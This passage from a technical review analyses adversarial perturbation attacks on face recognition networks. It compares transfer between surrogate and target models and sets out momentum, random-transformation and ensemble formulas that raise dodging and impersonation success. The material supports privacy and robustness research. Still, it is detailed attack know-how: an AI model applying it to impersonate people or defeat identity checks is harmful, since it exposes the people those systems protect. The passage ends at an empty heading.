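The appendices weaken the evidence for both gaps. When Tong and colleagues attacked open-set networks using one surrogate at a time, whole-image changes transferred between the ArcFace networks about 50% of the time. On the closed-set ArcFace networks, attacks from the best single surrogate trained on the target's own photos succeeded 39% to 55% of the time. This is the paper's closest like-for-like comparison, because the ArcFace networks shared training data in both settings, and it shows hardly any gap. Using an ensemble raised the closed-set rates to between 78% and 92%. The large whole-image gap on FaceNet may therefore reflect how much ensembles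 help in each setting.

The results for patterns on part of the face also look different. With single surrogates, most eyeglass and sticker attacks on open-set networks succeeded only about 20% of the time, far below the 79% and 54% for glasses in the main comparison. Using an ensemble could explain the gap, but it barely helped these attacks on closed-set networks, and the paper doesn't explain why it would help so much more on open-set ones.

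Success rates were also much lower in a later paper, *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* (2023), which used sticker and worn-mask attacks as baselines against nine face verification networks. Neither attack exceeded 17% in the black-box tests. This suggests that the earlier rates of 56% for stickers and 67% for worn masks are not typical of open-set systems, though it doesn't refute them because the setup was different, with FaceNet as the surrogate.

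Impersonation patterns that covered part of the face rarely transferred in either setting. On the closed-set systems, where each person had to pass as the next one on the list, they succeeded 0% to 2% of the time in the zero-knowledge condition. On the open-set systems, most succeeded less than 10% of the time in black-box tests. Changes to the whole image succeeded more often, at 11% to 23% on the closed-set systems.

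### One pattern for several people

Tong and colleagues also computed universal masks, each shared by a batch of N photos of different people. They did this with full access to the target, so the results concern robustness rather than transfer. The attack maximizes the smallest loss in the batch:

maximize minᵢ ℓ(xᵢ + δ) subject to |δ| ≤ ε

where ℓ is the classification loss for a closed-set system and the distance to the gallery photo for an open-set one. These are the dodging rates for whole-image changes:

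| Target | Closed-set, N = 5 | Open-set, N = 5 | Closed-set, N = 20 | Open-set, N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 86% | 89% | 15% | 53% |
| FaceNet | 100% | 2% | 21% | 2% |
| ArcFace18 | 100% | 96% | 8% | 46% |
| ArcFace50 | 80% | 91% | 5% | 47% |
| ArcFace101 | 91% | 68% | 3% | 41% |

They conclude that open-set systems are more fragile than closed-set systems to every type of universal change. At N = 20, this holds for four of the five networks, but open-set FaceNet appears almost immune to whole-image changes. At N = 5, the results are mixed even with FaceNet excluded.

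The FaceNet figures can't be a real measure of robustness, though. The attack on open-set FaceNet succeeded 100% of the time with one photo per mask. Given a batch of five photos, an attacker could compute a mask for one and ignore the rest, which would give a success rate of at least 20%. A rate of 2% therefore means that the optimization failed or that the table contains an error. The objective may be part of the problem, because it raises the smallest loss instead of counting successes and could leave every photo just short of the threshold. Closed-set ArcFace101 has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its 3% success rate at N = 20 is below the nearly 5% that single-photo masks would guarantee.

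The open-set advantage at N = 20 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A low closed-set rate may reflect a poor attack, and 100 photos in batches of 20 make only five masks, so the 100 outcomes are not independent. Some results for other pattern types also look like mistakes. The sticker result for open-set ArcFace50 drops from 100% at N = 10 to 0% at N = 20, while the other two ArcFace networks stay at 97% or above. The closed-set worn-mask results for ArcFace18 and ArcFace101 are identical in all four columns.

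### What else differed between the systems

The closed-set condition gave the attacker more information than the name "zero knowledge" suggests, because Tong and colleagues trained the surrogate on different photos of the same 100 people, so surrogate and target had exactly the same classes. An attack could lower the score of the same class that the target would use. The open-set surrogates were trained on other databases, with no deliberately shared list of people. This difference alone might explain why whole-image changes transferred better between the closed-set systems.

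The open-set attacker had a different advantage, because the test compared each probe with the same gallery photo that the attack had pushed it away from. Someone posting a photo online doesn't know which other photos a searcher holds, so the open-set rates of 26% and 55% probably overstate how well the attack would protect privacy.

The tests also used different photos, different people and different decision rules, and the strict verification threshold made dodging easier.

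The error rate on unmasked photos is also unknown, because the tables include these errors in the success rate and don't list them separately. If attacks never make recognition easier, other entries in the tables set upper limits on these errors. The limits for closed-set VGGFace and FaceNet are 5% and 1%, their error rates under the sticker attack. For the open-set versions, the limits are 26% and 2%. Ordinary errors therefore can't explain the 79% for eyeglass frames on VGGFace, but they could account for much of the 26% for whole-image changes. Some later papers report this baseline. *Adv-TGD* (2026), which covers impersonation with generated images, reports that unaltered photos already passed as the chosen person in 0.8% to 13.6% of attempts, depending on the target network and the photo set.

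Covering part of the face could also help an attack more against verification than against a classifier. Glasses or a worn mask hide features that the two photos would otherwise share, which lowers their similarity whatever the pattern. Tong and colleagues don't report a control with plain glasses or worn masks, so some of the open-set success may come from just covering the face. For glasses, this probably doesn't explain most of the success, since the single-surrogate attacks covered the same area and usually succeeded only about 20% of the time.

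The main comparison has only two targets and too many other differences to isolate the effect of the open-set setting. Its whole-image results are consistent with open-set systems being harder to fool, but also with the task being easier for the closed-set surrogates.

### Changing the attack instead of the system

In 2020, Zhong and Deng ran a better-controlled experiment on a narrower question, using only open-set systems and varying only the attack. They trained a ResNet-50 with the softmax loss on four databases: CASIA-WebFace, VGGFace2, MS-Celeb-1M and IMDb-Face, which has 1.7 million photos of 59,000 people. They then tried to make 10,000 pairs of photos of different people pass as matches, using 13 steps and ε = 10.

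The label-level attack used the surrogate's top prediction of the chosen person's identity in place of a true label. Each cell lists the label-level attack's hit rate, followed by the feature-level attack's.

| Surrogate trained on | Target: WebFace | Target: IMDb-Face | Target: VGGFace2 | Target: MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | – | 2.00% / 11.10% | 1.25% / 7.29% | 1.17% / 4.95% |
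| IMDb-Face | 4.03% / 30.90% | – | 2.34% / 15.67% | 2.27% / 12.71% |
| VGGFace2 | 31.92% / 65.95% | 28.00% / 53.90% | – | 16.01% / 32.24% |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 15.20% / 36.43% | 18.34% / 37.57% | 11.65% / 25.19% | – |

The feature-level attack had a higher hit rate than the other attack for all 12 pairs of networks, averaging 27.8% against 11.2%. It also did better for all 12 when both attacks took a single step. The 10,000 photo pairs reuse only 100 source photos and 100 target photos, so the rates are less precise than they would be with 10,000 independent pairs. But both attacks used the same photos, networks and thresholds, and chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent difference.

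Zhong and Deng give two reasons. A label-level attack is harder to carry out, and has less in common between surrogate and target, without accurate labels and with a very large number of classes. Embedding spaces are more similar across networks.

The pattern in the table fits the first reason. With the WebFace and IMDb-Face surrogates, the feature-level attack was about four to eight times as successful, but with the VGGFace2 and MS-Celeb-1M surrogates it was only about twice as successful. The photos of the people to impersonate came from VGGFace2, so the VGGFace2 surrogate may well have had a correct class for many of them, and MS-Celeb-1M probably covered some of them too. But wrong labels can't be the whole explanation if the feature-level attack still doubled the success rate where the labels were probably right.

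The second reason is harder to assess, because networks with similar embedding spaces can still rely on different parts of the face. *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025) reports that the most important facial features differ between recognition networks.

There is also a geometric reason, which applies even when the label is right. Bai, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification*, point out that a label-level attack can push an image across a class boundary without much changing its distance to another image. Suppose a probe's embedding is 45 degrees from the person's gallery photo and 5 degrees from the nearest class boundary. Moving it 6 degrees directly away from the gallery photo changes its class but lowers the cosine similarity only from 0.71 to 0.63, so a verification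 system with a threshold of 0.30 still accepts the pair. An attack that uses its full budget moves the embedding further, but not necessarily away from the gallery photo.

On closed-set systems, a label-level attack can outperform a feature-level attack when the perturbation budget is small. Zheng and colleagues tested both kinds of attack, with full access to the network, on open-set bird retrieval, where the training and test species differed, and on closed-set classification of CIFAR-10 photos. In bird retrieval at ε = 8, the iterative label-level attack reduced correct top matches from 44.53% to 13.50%, and the feature-level attack reduced them to 7.95%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, the label-level attack reduced top-1 accuracy to 4.98%, compared with 27.58% for the feature-level attack. At ε = 8, the feature-level attack was stronger, reducing accuracy to 1.81%, compared with 4.74% for the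 label-level attack.

They attribute the weak start to the feature-level attack lowering the correct class's score without raising any particular competitor's, so a confident classifier's top prediction can take longer to change. The attack was much better at pushing the correct class out of the top five.

A fair comparison therefore needs an attack suited to each system, and Tong and colleagues used one for each. A study that ran the same label-level attack on both kinds of system would make open-set systems look more robust than they are. In Zhong and Deng's experiment, switching attacks raised the hit rate for one pair of networks from 4.03% to 30.90%.

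This mistake may have contributed to the belief that open-set systems are hard to attack. *Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification* (2024) still describes earlier classification attacks as "inapplicable" to open-set models. That is too strong, because a label-level attack reached 31.92% on an open-set face network, though such attacks work much less well than they could.

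### Later tests and the decision rule

No study from 2023 to 2026 appears to have repeated the closed-set and open-set comparison on faces. Most transfer studies now attack only open-set networks, as Gong, Hu and colleagues had already done in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-Set Recognition* (2020). They compared transfer attacks with random search and found both face and pedestrian recognition systems vulnerable. Some papers with "open-set" in the title address a different problem. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023), for example, covers white-box attacks on classifiers that must detect when an image belongs to none of their known classes.

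The later tests show how much open-set networks differ from each other. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2024), the basic feature-level attack from one surrogate succeeded 39.2% of the time on one target, 14.1% on a second and 12.6% on a third. That range of about 27 points is nearly as wide as the 28-point whole-image gap between closed-set and open-set FaceNet, so two targets are too few to separate the effect of the setting from ordinary variation between networks.

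*AS2T* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes three speaker recognition tasks that can share the same embeddings and scores, and the same scheme works for faces. Let S_i be the score of a probe for enrolled person i. Closed-set identification returns the person with the highest score. Open-set identification does the same but rejects the probe if the highest score is below a threshold θ. Verification checks a single person's score against θ. Here, "closed-set" means that the system never rejects a probe, whether or not the network was trained on the enrolled people.

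With the network, gallery and masks held fixed, person y avoids recognition under these conditions:

- **Closed-set identification:** S_y < max S_j over all other people j
- **Open-set identification:** S_y < max S_j over all other people j, or S_y < θ
- **Verification:** S_y < θ

Every mask that dodges closed-set identification therefore also dodges open-set identification, so a rejection threshold can make dodging easier but never harder. The threshold never makes impersonation easier and can make it harder, because the chosen person must both score highest and reach θ. Verification can be easier or harder to attack than closed-set identification.

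So if open-set identification turns out to be harder to dodge, the threshold can't be the reason. The only other possible explanation on the target's side is training, since a network may be easier or harder to fool about people who weren't in its training data. The only hint is a side result of Zhong and Deng's experiment, which took the source photos from MS-Celeb-1M and the photos of the people to impersonate from VGGFace2. For every surrogate, the feature-level attack had its lowest hit rates on target models trained on one of those two databases. That would suggest that people in the training data are harder to attack, the opposite of the common claim, but these were also the two largest databases, which could explain the result just as well.

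A clean test would compare two copies of the target that have the same architecture, loss function and amount of training data, with the protected people included in the training data of only one. The surrogate's training data would include none of these people, and the attacker would use reference photos that are not in the gallery. The experimenter could then apply all three decision rules to the same scores, add a trained classification layer to the copy trained on the protected people, and count only photos that every system recognized without a mask.

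The experiment would also need more photos. With 100 per system and success rates near 50%, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is at least about 20 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point gap with the same reliability takes about 1,600 photos per system, or fewer if both systems receive the same masked photos and the analysis compares their results photo by photo.

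## Experiments on which surrogate and target models are paired

Face networks differ in their training photos, loss function and architecture, and any of these differences could stop a mask from transferring. To measure the effects, researchers compute masks on every network in a set, test them on all the others, and list the success rates in a table with one row per surrogate and one column per target. If the networks differ in only one respect, such as the loss function, a low rate is probably due to that difference.

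### Changing one factor at a time

In 2020, Zhong and Deng built three grids from ten networks. All three include the same ResNet-50, trained on CASIA-WebFace with the softmax loss. One grid varies the training database, another the loss function and the third the architecture. The rates below are for the plain feature-level attack, used for impersonation at ε = 10 and a FAR of 0.001.

Of the four databases, VGGFace2 gave the best surrogate. Its masks had an average hit rate of 50.7% on the other three networks, compared with 33.1% for MS-Celeb-1M, 19.8% for IMDb-Face and 7.8% for CASIA-WebFace.

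Changing only the loss function gave these hit rates:

| Surrogate trained with | Target: softmax | Target: triplet | Target: CosFace | Target: ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | – | 9.92% | 20.69% | 24.36% |
| Triplet | 27.17% | – | 57.82% | 61.32% |
| CosFace | 11.78% | 14.13% | – | 31.56% |
| ArcFace | 6.43% | 7.93% | 16.89% | – |

The architecture grid compares ResNet-50 with three other designs. SENet-50 adds units that reweight a ResNet's channels, MobileNet is a small network designed for phones, and Inception-ResNet applies filters of several sizes in parallel.

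| Surrogate | Target: ResNet-50 | Target: SENet-50 | Target: MobileNet | Target: Inception-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 39.91% | 13.46% | 11.62% |
| SENet-50 | 52.13% | – | 18.49% | 15.32% |
| MobileNet | 12.92% | 12.76% | – | 4.19% |
| Inception-ResNet | 18.54% | 17.84% | 9.32% | – |

Masks transferred best between ResNet-50 and SENet-50, which share the same kind of building block. The other ten pairings average only 13.4%.

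The averages for the whole grids are 27.8% for databases, 24.2% for losses and 18.9% for architectures. This suggests that a change of architecture does the most to block transfer. But every network in the loss and architecture grids learned from CASIA-WebFace, which gave the weakest surrogate in the database grid, so the averages aren't comparable. It is fairer to use only the results that involve the basic network:

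| Factor that differs | Average hit rate, basic network as surrogate | Average hit rate, basic network as target |
|---|---|---|
| Database | 7.8% | 44.4% |
| Loss | 18.3% | 15.1% |
| Architecture | 21.7% | 27.9% |

Of the three factors, a different database hurts transfer the most when the basic network is the surrogate and the least when it is the target. The basic network was trained on CASIA-WebFace, the smallest of the four databases, so each change of database also paired it with a network trained on more photos. The grids therefore don't support a fixed ranking of the factors.

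### Why the direction matters

Masks made on the triplet network impersonated the chosen person on the ArcFace network 61.32% of the time, but masks made on the ArcFace network did so on the triplet network only 7.93% of the time. Gradient alignment can't explain this gap, because the angle between the two networks' gradients for a photo is the same in both directions. The gap must come from differences in the targets' sensitivity or thresholds, or from effects the linear approximation leaves out.

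The asymmetry follows a pattern. In each of Zhong and Deng's grids, it is possible to rank the four networks so that, for every pair, masks transfer better from the higher-ranked network to the lower-ranked one:

- **Databases:** VGGFace2, MS-Celeb-1M, IMDb-Face, CASIA-WebFace
- **Losses:** triplet, softmax, CosFace, ArcFace
- **Architectures:** Inception-ResNet, SENet-50, ResNet-50, MobileNet

If the better direction for each pair were chosen at random, a grid of four networks would allow such a ranking 3 times in 8, and all three grids would allow one about 5% of the time. The asymmetry therefore seems to depend mostly on traits of the individual networks and less on how well two networks match.

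One such trait is how easy a network is to fool. Yang and colleagues measured this with full access to networks that shared an architecture but had different losses. With the basic iterative attack, the median change needed for impersonation was 1.41 pixel values for the softmax network, 1.25 for ArcFace and 1.09 for CosFace. This fits the loss grid, where CosFace and ArcFace were the easiest targets. For dodging, the order was reversed, with medians of 1.66 for softmax, 1.72 for ArcFace and 1.78 for CosFace. The loss grid may therefore be a poor guide for people who want privacy, since they need dodging.

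Another possible reason is that the basic attack fits some surrogates too closely. When Zhong and Deng added momentum and random image transformations, the hit rate rose to 96.67% from triplet to ArcFace and to 84.20% from ArcFace to triplet. An ArcFace surrogate can evidently produce masks that work on the triplet network, though the basic attack rarely finds them.

### Why VGGFace2 beat a larger database

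MS-Celeb-1M has about three times as many photos as VGGFace2 before cleaning, and about ten times as many people. But masks made with the surrogate trained on VGGFace2 averaged 59.9% on the two targets tested with both surrogates, compared with 37.0% for masks made with the one trained on MS-Celeb-1M.

VGGFace2 has more photos of each person, about 363 compared with 100, and they vary widely in pose, age and lighting. A network trained on them may learn features that hold across many photos of the same face, and other networks may be more likely to share those features. But the number of photos per person can't be the whole explanation, because IMDb-Face has only about 29 per person and still produced a better surrogate than CASIA-WebFace, which has about 47.

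The test may also have favoured VGGFace2, which supplied the photos of the people to impersonate. If the VGGFace2 surrogate had trained on many of them, its embedding of a single photo may have represented the person more accurately, and an attack that moves toward a more accurate embedding should transfer better. MS-Celeb-1M was similarly linked to the photos that the attack altered, but an impersonation mask has to move the embedding away from the person in those photos anyway.

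VGGFace2's lead also depended on the attack and the target. With Zhong and Deng's strongest single-surrogate attack, surrogates trained on VGGFace2 averaged 95.1% on the same two targets and those trained on MS-Celeb-1M averaged 92.5%, though rates this high leave little room for a gap. On the commercial service Face++, groups of three surrogates trained on VGGFace2 did slightly better than groups trained on MS-Celeb-1M at a lenient threshold and slightly worse at a strict one. A test of whether VGGFace2 makes better surrogates would have to use people who appear in none of the training databases.

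### Fifteen networks and both goals

Zhong and Deng's grids cover only impersonation. In RobFR, released in 2020 and revised in 2021, Yang and colleagues tested both impersonation and dodging on 15 networks, with a budget of 8. Each network served as the surrogate for attacks on the other 14, giving 210 pairings for each attack and goal. The photos came from LFW, with 3,000 same-person pairs for dodging and 3,000 different-person pairs for impersonation.

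Six of the networks had different architectures but the same loss, CosFace, and five had the same architecture, IResNet50, but different losses. The other four were public versions of FaceNet, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace, which differed in several ways at once.

Yang and colleagues found that masks transferred well within an architecture family. This agrees with the high rates between ResNet-50 and SENet-50.

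They also found that masks transferred well among networks trained with angular-margin losses, such as CosFace and ArcFace, and attributed this to the similar losses. Zhong and Deng's grid of surrogate and target losses suggests a simpler reason, at least for impersonation. The ArcFace network was an easy target for every surrogate, and CosFace masks had no special advantage against it. CosFace masks fooled the ArcFace network 2.2 times as often as the triplet network, while for softmax masks, made without any margin, the ratio was 2.5. ArcFace and softmax masks each fooled the CosFace network 2.1 times as often as the triplet network.

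Lightweight networks, such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet, were easy to fool with masks made on other networks. They were also easier to fool when the attacker had full access to the model. The median change needed for dodging was 1.17 to 1.44 pixel values on the five lightweight networks, compared with 1.59 on a ResNet50 trained with the same loss. Yang and colleagues suggest that lightweight networks may be vulnerable to transfer because many of them build on ResNet's residual units.

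Zhong and Deng's MobileNet doesn't fit this finding. Masks from Inception-ResNet succeeded on it only 9.32% of the time, about half as often as on ResNet-50 or SENet-50. The loss may explain part of the difference, because MobileNet was trained with the softmax loss and Yang and colleagues' lightweight networks with the CosFace loss. MobileNet was also the worst surrogate in the architecture grid, with an average hit rate of 10.0%, so a small network may be a poor choice for computing masks even if it runs quickly at home.

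FaceNet was the hardest surrogate to transfer from. Yang and colleagues note that it combines an Inception-ResNet architecture with the triplet loss, both unusual among their 15 networks. The triplet loss is unlikely to be the cause, because it gave the best surrogate in Zhong and Deng's loss grid, averaging 48.8%. Inception-ResNet surrogates averaged 15.2% in the architecture grid, so the architecture is a more plausible explanation.

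FaceNet's input size could also matter. It takes images of 160 by 160 pixels, while many other face networks take 112 by 112. Resizing a photo samples it at particular positions, and a mask made of fine detail may work only at those positions. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) shifted the sampling positions by half an output pixel and changed nothing else. This lowered the success rate of a standard momentum attack by 55.5 percentage points on one network and by 11.0 points on FaceNet.

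In the main test by Parlayıcı and colleagues, FaceNet was the only one of four networks with the larger input. Forcing it to sample photos at the same positions as the surrogates made it behave more like the others. They conclude that some of the apparent transfer between architectures comes from shared sampling positions. A smoother mask, which depends less on exact positions, raised the success rate on FaceNet from 47.0% to 70.7%.

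Yang and colleagues resized every face to 112 by 112 pixels before each network adjusted it to its own input size. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested a different procedure, so the size of any effect of resizing in RobFR is unknown. But a low rate for FaceNet isn't necessarily evidence that it learned different facial features.

### Architecture or training data

In *FACESEC*, Tong and colleagues concluded that knowing the target's architecture helps an attacker significantly more than knowing its training data. The table shows their closed-set results for whole-image changes, averaged over five targets.

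| What the attacker knows | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76% | 16% |
| Training data only | 79% | 22% |
| Architecture only | 91% | 58% |
| Both | 98% | 97% |

Knowing the training data adds 3 points for dodging and 6 for impersonation. Knowing the architecture adds 16 and 42.

The design probably understates the importance of the training data, because even the attacker who didn't know that data had surrogates trained on the same 100 people. A real attacker would rarely have such a close substitute for the target's training data.

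Tong and colleagues started each closed-set network from the public open-set network with the same architecture. If they prepared the surrogates in the same way, a surrogate that shared the target's architecture also shared its starting weights. This could explain why impersonation on FaceNet succeeded 100% of the time when the attacker knew only the architecture, the same rate as with full access.

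Attackers who knew the architecture were at a disadvantage because they used only one surrogate, while those who didn't know it used an ensemble of four. On the 50-layer ArcFace network, the ensemble did better for dodging, at 87% compared with 81% for the single surrogate.

The open-set results avoid the problem of shared classes. Masks made on a FaceNet trained on VGGFace2 fooled a FaceNet trained on CASIA-WebFace 94% of the time. The rate was only about 50% among ArcFace networks with 18, 50 and 101 layers that shared their training data. Masks therefore transferred better between the two FaceNets, despite their different training data, than among ArcFace networks of different depths.

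But this pair of databases is favourable. In Zhong and Deng's database grid, transfer from VGGFace2 to CASIA-WebFace had a hit rate of 65.95%, the highest in any of the three grids, while transfer in the opposite direction, with the same two networks, had a hit rate of 7.29%. The 94% may therefore be due as much to the choice and direction of the databases as to the shared architecture, although it is a dodging rate and may not follow the same pattern.

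FaceNet may also be an easier target than ArcFace. With full access to the public versions of both networks, Yang and colleagues needed a median change of 1.17 pixel values to dodge FaceNet and 1.53 to dodge ArcFace. A fair test would attack the same FaceNet model using two surrogates, one that shares only its architecture and one that shares only its training data.

The advantage also depends on the kind of change made to the photo. Tong and colleagues note that architecture and training data mattered about equally in some open-set tests. In both cases, stickers rarely transferred, while patterned masks worn on the face often did.

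The evidence that a similar architecture helps masks transfer is good, since it comes from several kinds of network and from both dodging and impersonation. The evidence that architecture matters more than training data is much weaker. All four networks in the database grid had the same architecture, but their hit rates ranged from 4.95% to 65.95%.

### Tests on newer networks

Many recent studies still use old targets. Parlayıcı and colleagues examined 13 protection methods from 2021 to 2026 and found that ten used the same four decision thresholds, one each for IR152, IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace. Researchers usually compute a mask on three of these networks and test it on the fourth. This gives a success rate for each target but can't separate the effects of individual factors, because each target is tested with a different set of surrogates and the networks differ in several ways.

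*Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025) does pair surrogate and target models in a grid. It groups networks by architecture and loss, includes several that share the IResNet50 architecture, and covers both dodging and impersonation. But its main networks are again FaceNet, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace, which all date from 2018 or earlier.

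Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image*, tested person-specific masks from three surrogates on six targets. On one test set, the average protection success rate varied by only 3 points between surrogates trained with different losses, but by 17 points between targets. The surrogates may have differed so little partly because the masks could change selected pixels by up to 32, which left most rates above 80%.

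Attacks can transfer very strongly between networks trained with margin losses. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) altered photos using ArcFace and compared them with the originals on three other networks. On average, cosine similarity fell by about 0.98 on the CosFace and SphereFace networks and by about 0.99 on ElasticFace, which uses a newer margin loss. An unaltered photo has a similarity of 1 with itself, so the altered photos ended up with similarities near 0, almost as low as for photos of strangers. The test didn't include a softmax or triplet network for comparison, so it can't show that the shared type of loss was responsible.

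Parlayıcı and colleagues also tested masks on three newer networks. Two of them, a ResNet-50 and the lightweight MobileFaceNet, have different architectures but were both trained on WebFace600K, a database of about 600,000 people. These two served only as targets, so the test doesn't show how well masks made using them would transfer.

None of these experiments changes one factor at a time among current networks. They can't show whether the older findings apply to AdaFace, a newer loss that adjusts its margin to image quality, or to vision transformers and networks trained on synthetic faces. In object recognition, attacks transfer poorly from a ResNet-50 to a vision transformer, which suggests that the change to transformers could matter a lot.

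Results for deepfake detectors, which classify a face as real or fake, are more mixed. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) measured transfer among 60 detectors, including convolutional networks and transformers. Attacks from transformers to convolutional networks did 2.3 points worse than attacks in the other direction on one measure and 0.9 points better on another. The 2.3-point difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These comparisons cover only the direction of transfer, so transfer between the two types could still be weaker than transfer within each type.

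### Factors the grids leave out

Zhong and Deng's four databases, four losses and four architectures could form 64 networks, which would give 4,032 pairings of surrogate and target. The three grids test ten of the networks and 36 of the pairings. They can't show, for example, whether the triplet loss would still give the best surrogate if all the networks had trained on MS-Celeb-1M.

Each setting also appears in just one network, so a difference between two losses could come from other details of training. For example, AM-Softmax and the CosFace loss use the same formula, and in RobFR, Yang and colleagues tested each with an IResNet50. Yet the best squared-distance threshold was 1.083 for the AM-Softmax network and 1.552 for the CosFace network, and the median change needed for dodging was 1.41 and 1.78 pixel values, respectively. These two networks differed more than the softmax and ArcFace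 networks did, despite sharing an architecture and loss formula. Training several copies of each network would show how much of the variation in a grid is due to such details.

Less controlled grids also vary several factors at once. FaceNet differs from most of RobFR's networks in architecture, loss and input size, so we can't tell from its results which of these matters. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* addresses the same problem by comparing groups of detectors matched on their other characteristics, rather than drawing explanations from single entries.

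The grids also leave out everything that happens to a photo before it reaches the network. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, computed and tested masks on the same ArcFace network and changed only the face detector. This reduced the success rate by up to 78%. With the detectors Dlib and OpenCV, the tool LowKey succeeded 23% of the time when one was used to compute the masks and the other to test them, and 97% when the two were swapped, so a large asymmetry doesn't require two different networks.

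A mask user usually doesn't know the target's training data, loss or architecture, so a surrogate's lowest rate across targets may be more useful than its average. In Zhong and Deng's grids, the training set with the highest minimum was VGGFace2 (32.24%), the loss was triplet loss (27.17%) and the architecture was SENet-50 (15.32%). They did not test a network that combined all three.

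## Experiments on how the mask is computed

The low transfer rates in Zhong and Deng's grids come from the simplest version of the attack. Changing only the calculation, with the same networks, photos and budget, raised one of those rates from 4.95% to 64.00%. The changes all aim to keep a mask from fitting too closely to the network it was computed on.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

Zhong and Deng ran the impersonation attack on 100 pairs of photos, using a ResNet-50 trained on CASIA-WebFace as the surrogate. After each step, they measured the distance between the altered photo and the photo of the person to impersonate, both on the surrogate and on three target networks. The plain attack kept reducing the distance on the surrogate, but the distances on the targets stayed well above it. Raising the number of steps from 13 to 1,500 barely changed the plain attack's success rate on unseen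 networks, because the extra steps made changes that mainly affect the surrogate.

This is much like overfitting in ordinary training, with the mask's pixel values as the parameters and the surrogate as the only training example. At each step, part of the surrogate's gradient points in a direction that would also work on other face networks, and the rest is specific to the surrogate. The plain attack follows both parts equally.

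On object classifiers, a stronger attack can transfer worse because it overfits the surrogate model. In the review by Wang and colleagues, an attack with one large step fooled its ResNet-50 surrogate 49.2% of the time, while an attack with ten small steps almost always succeeded. The one-step attack transferred better to VGG-16, fooling it 54.6% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the ten-step attack.

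Stopping early doesn't work as well on faces. Across Zhong and Deng's 12 database pairings, the one-step attack averaged 13.1% and the 13-step attack averaged 27.8%. From CASIA-WebFace to MS-Celeb-1M, though, the one-step attack did slightly better, at 6.11% compared with 4.95%.

### Momentum

The simplest remedy is to keep a running total of past gradients and follow its sign instead of the sign of the latest gradient. For dodging, with D as the distance to the reference photo and α as the step size, the rule is

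g_new = μ·g_old + ∇D / ‖∇D‖₁

new photo = clip(photo + α·sign(g_new))

Dividing each gradient by its total size gives every step the same weight. The constant μ controls how quickly old gradients fade. Zhong and Deng, and Yang and colleagues, both set it to 1, so old gradients keep their full weight.

Suppose a pixel's scaled gradient over five steps is 3, 2, −1, 2 and −1. The plain attack moves the pixel up, up, down, up and down, for a net change of one step up. The momentum attack follows the sign of the running total, which is 3, 5, 4, 6 and 5, so it moves the pixel up all five times. Momentum therefore favors directions that persist from step to step over those that keep changing sign.

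In the database grid, momentum raised the average hit rate from 27.8% to 39.1%. This gain didn't come from a stronger attack on the surrogate. When Yang and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the target, dodging with momentum needed a slightly larger change on all 15 of their networks. On the public ArcFace network, for example, the median change rose from 1.53 to 1.62 pixel values.

### Random changes to the photo

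Another remedy is to transform the photo randomly before each gradient calculation:

g_new = μ·g_old + ∇D(T(photo)) / ‖∇D(T(photo))‖₁

Zhong and Deng used random shifts, rotations and changes of scale for T, and chose a new transformation at every step. Backpropagation carries the gradient through the transformation to the original pixels. If a pattern works only when the face is in one exact position, its contributions tend to cancel over many steps. Adding random noise to the photo had little effect.

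The average hit rate in the database grid was 78.7% with momentum and input variation together, twice the rate with momentum alone. There are no results for input variation without momentum, so it isn't clear how much of this gain depends on combining the two.

Croft and colleagues applied the same idea to the software that prepares photos for the network. At each step, they averaged the attack's loss over nine versions of this preparation, five with crops from different face detectors and four with different resizing methods. This improved transfer to other preprocessing by up to 27%. The surrogate and target were the same network, so this figure does not include any gain against an unknown network.

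### Several surrogates at once

An ensemble attack computes the gradient on K surrogates and follows a weighted average:

g_new = μ·g_old + G / ‖G‖, where G = Σ w_k ∇D_k

A simple model shows why this helps and why the choice of surrogates matters. Suppose the part of each gradient that is peculiar to its surrogate has variance σ², and that these parts have correlation ρ between any two surrogates. In an equal-weight average, the shared part stays the same, while the variance of the peculiar part falls to

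σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

With four unrelated surrogates, the variance falls to a quarter. If ρ is 0.5, it falls only to 62.5%, and no number of surrogates can bring it below half. Adding a different kind of network should therefore help more than adding another similar one.

In *FACESEC*, Tong and colleagues tested momentum and ensembles separately and together. The table shows dodging rates for whole-image changes on closed-set systems at ε = 8.

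| Target | One surrogate | One, with momentum | Four surrogates | Four, with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 8% | 16% | 43% | 51% |
| FaceNet | 42% | 52% | 73% | 83% |
| ArcFace18 | 42% | 51% | 87% | 92% |
| ArcFace50 | 35% | 55% | 86% | 90% |
| ArcFace101 | 32% | 39% | 71% | 78% |

On FaceNet, momentum adds 10 points with either one or four surrogates, and the ensemble adds 31 points with or without momentum. Across the five targets, the ensemble adds an average of 40 points on its own and momentum adds 11. Each rate comes from only 100 photos, so a 10-point gain on one target could be due to chance, but momentum helped in all ten comparisons.

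Each row uses the single surrogate, out of four, that worked best on that target. A person masking a photo couldn't know which one that is, so the gain over a surrogate picked at random would be larger. The surrogates were also trained on the same data as the target, so the rates are probably higher than a real user could expect.

The two remedies together added at most 11 points for eyeglass frames and 4 for stickers, so overfitting to the surrogate may not be the main obstacle for those attacks.

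Newer methods such as *Adv-TGD* still rely on ensembles, usually of three surrogates.

### Dropout inside the surrogate

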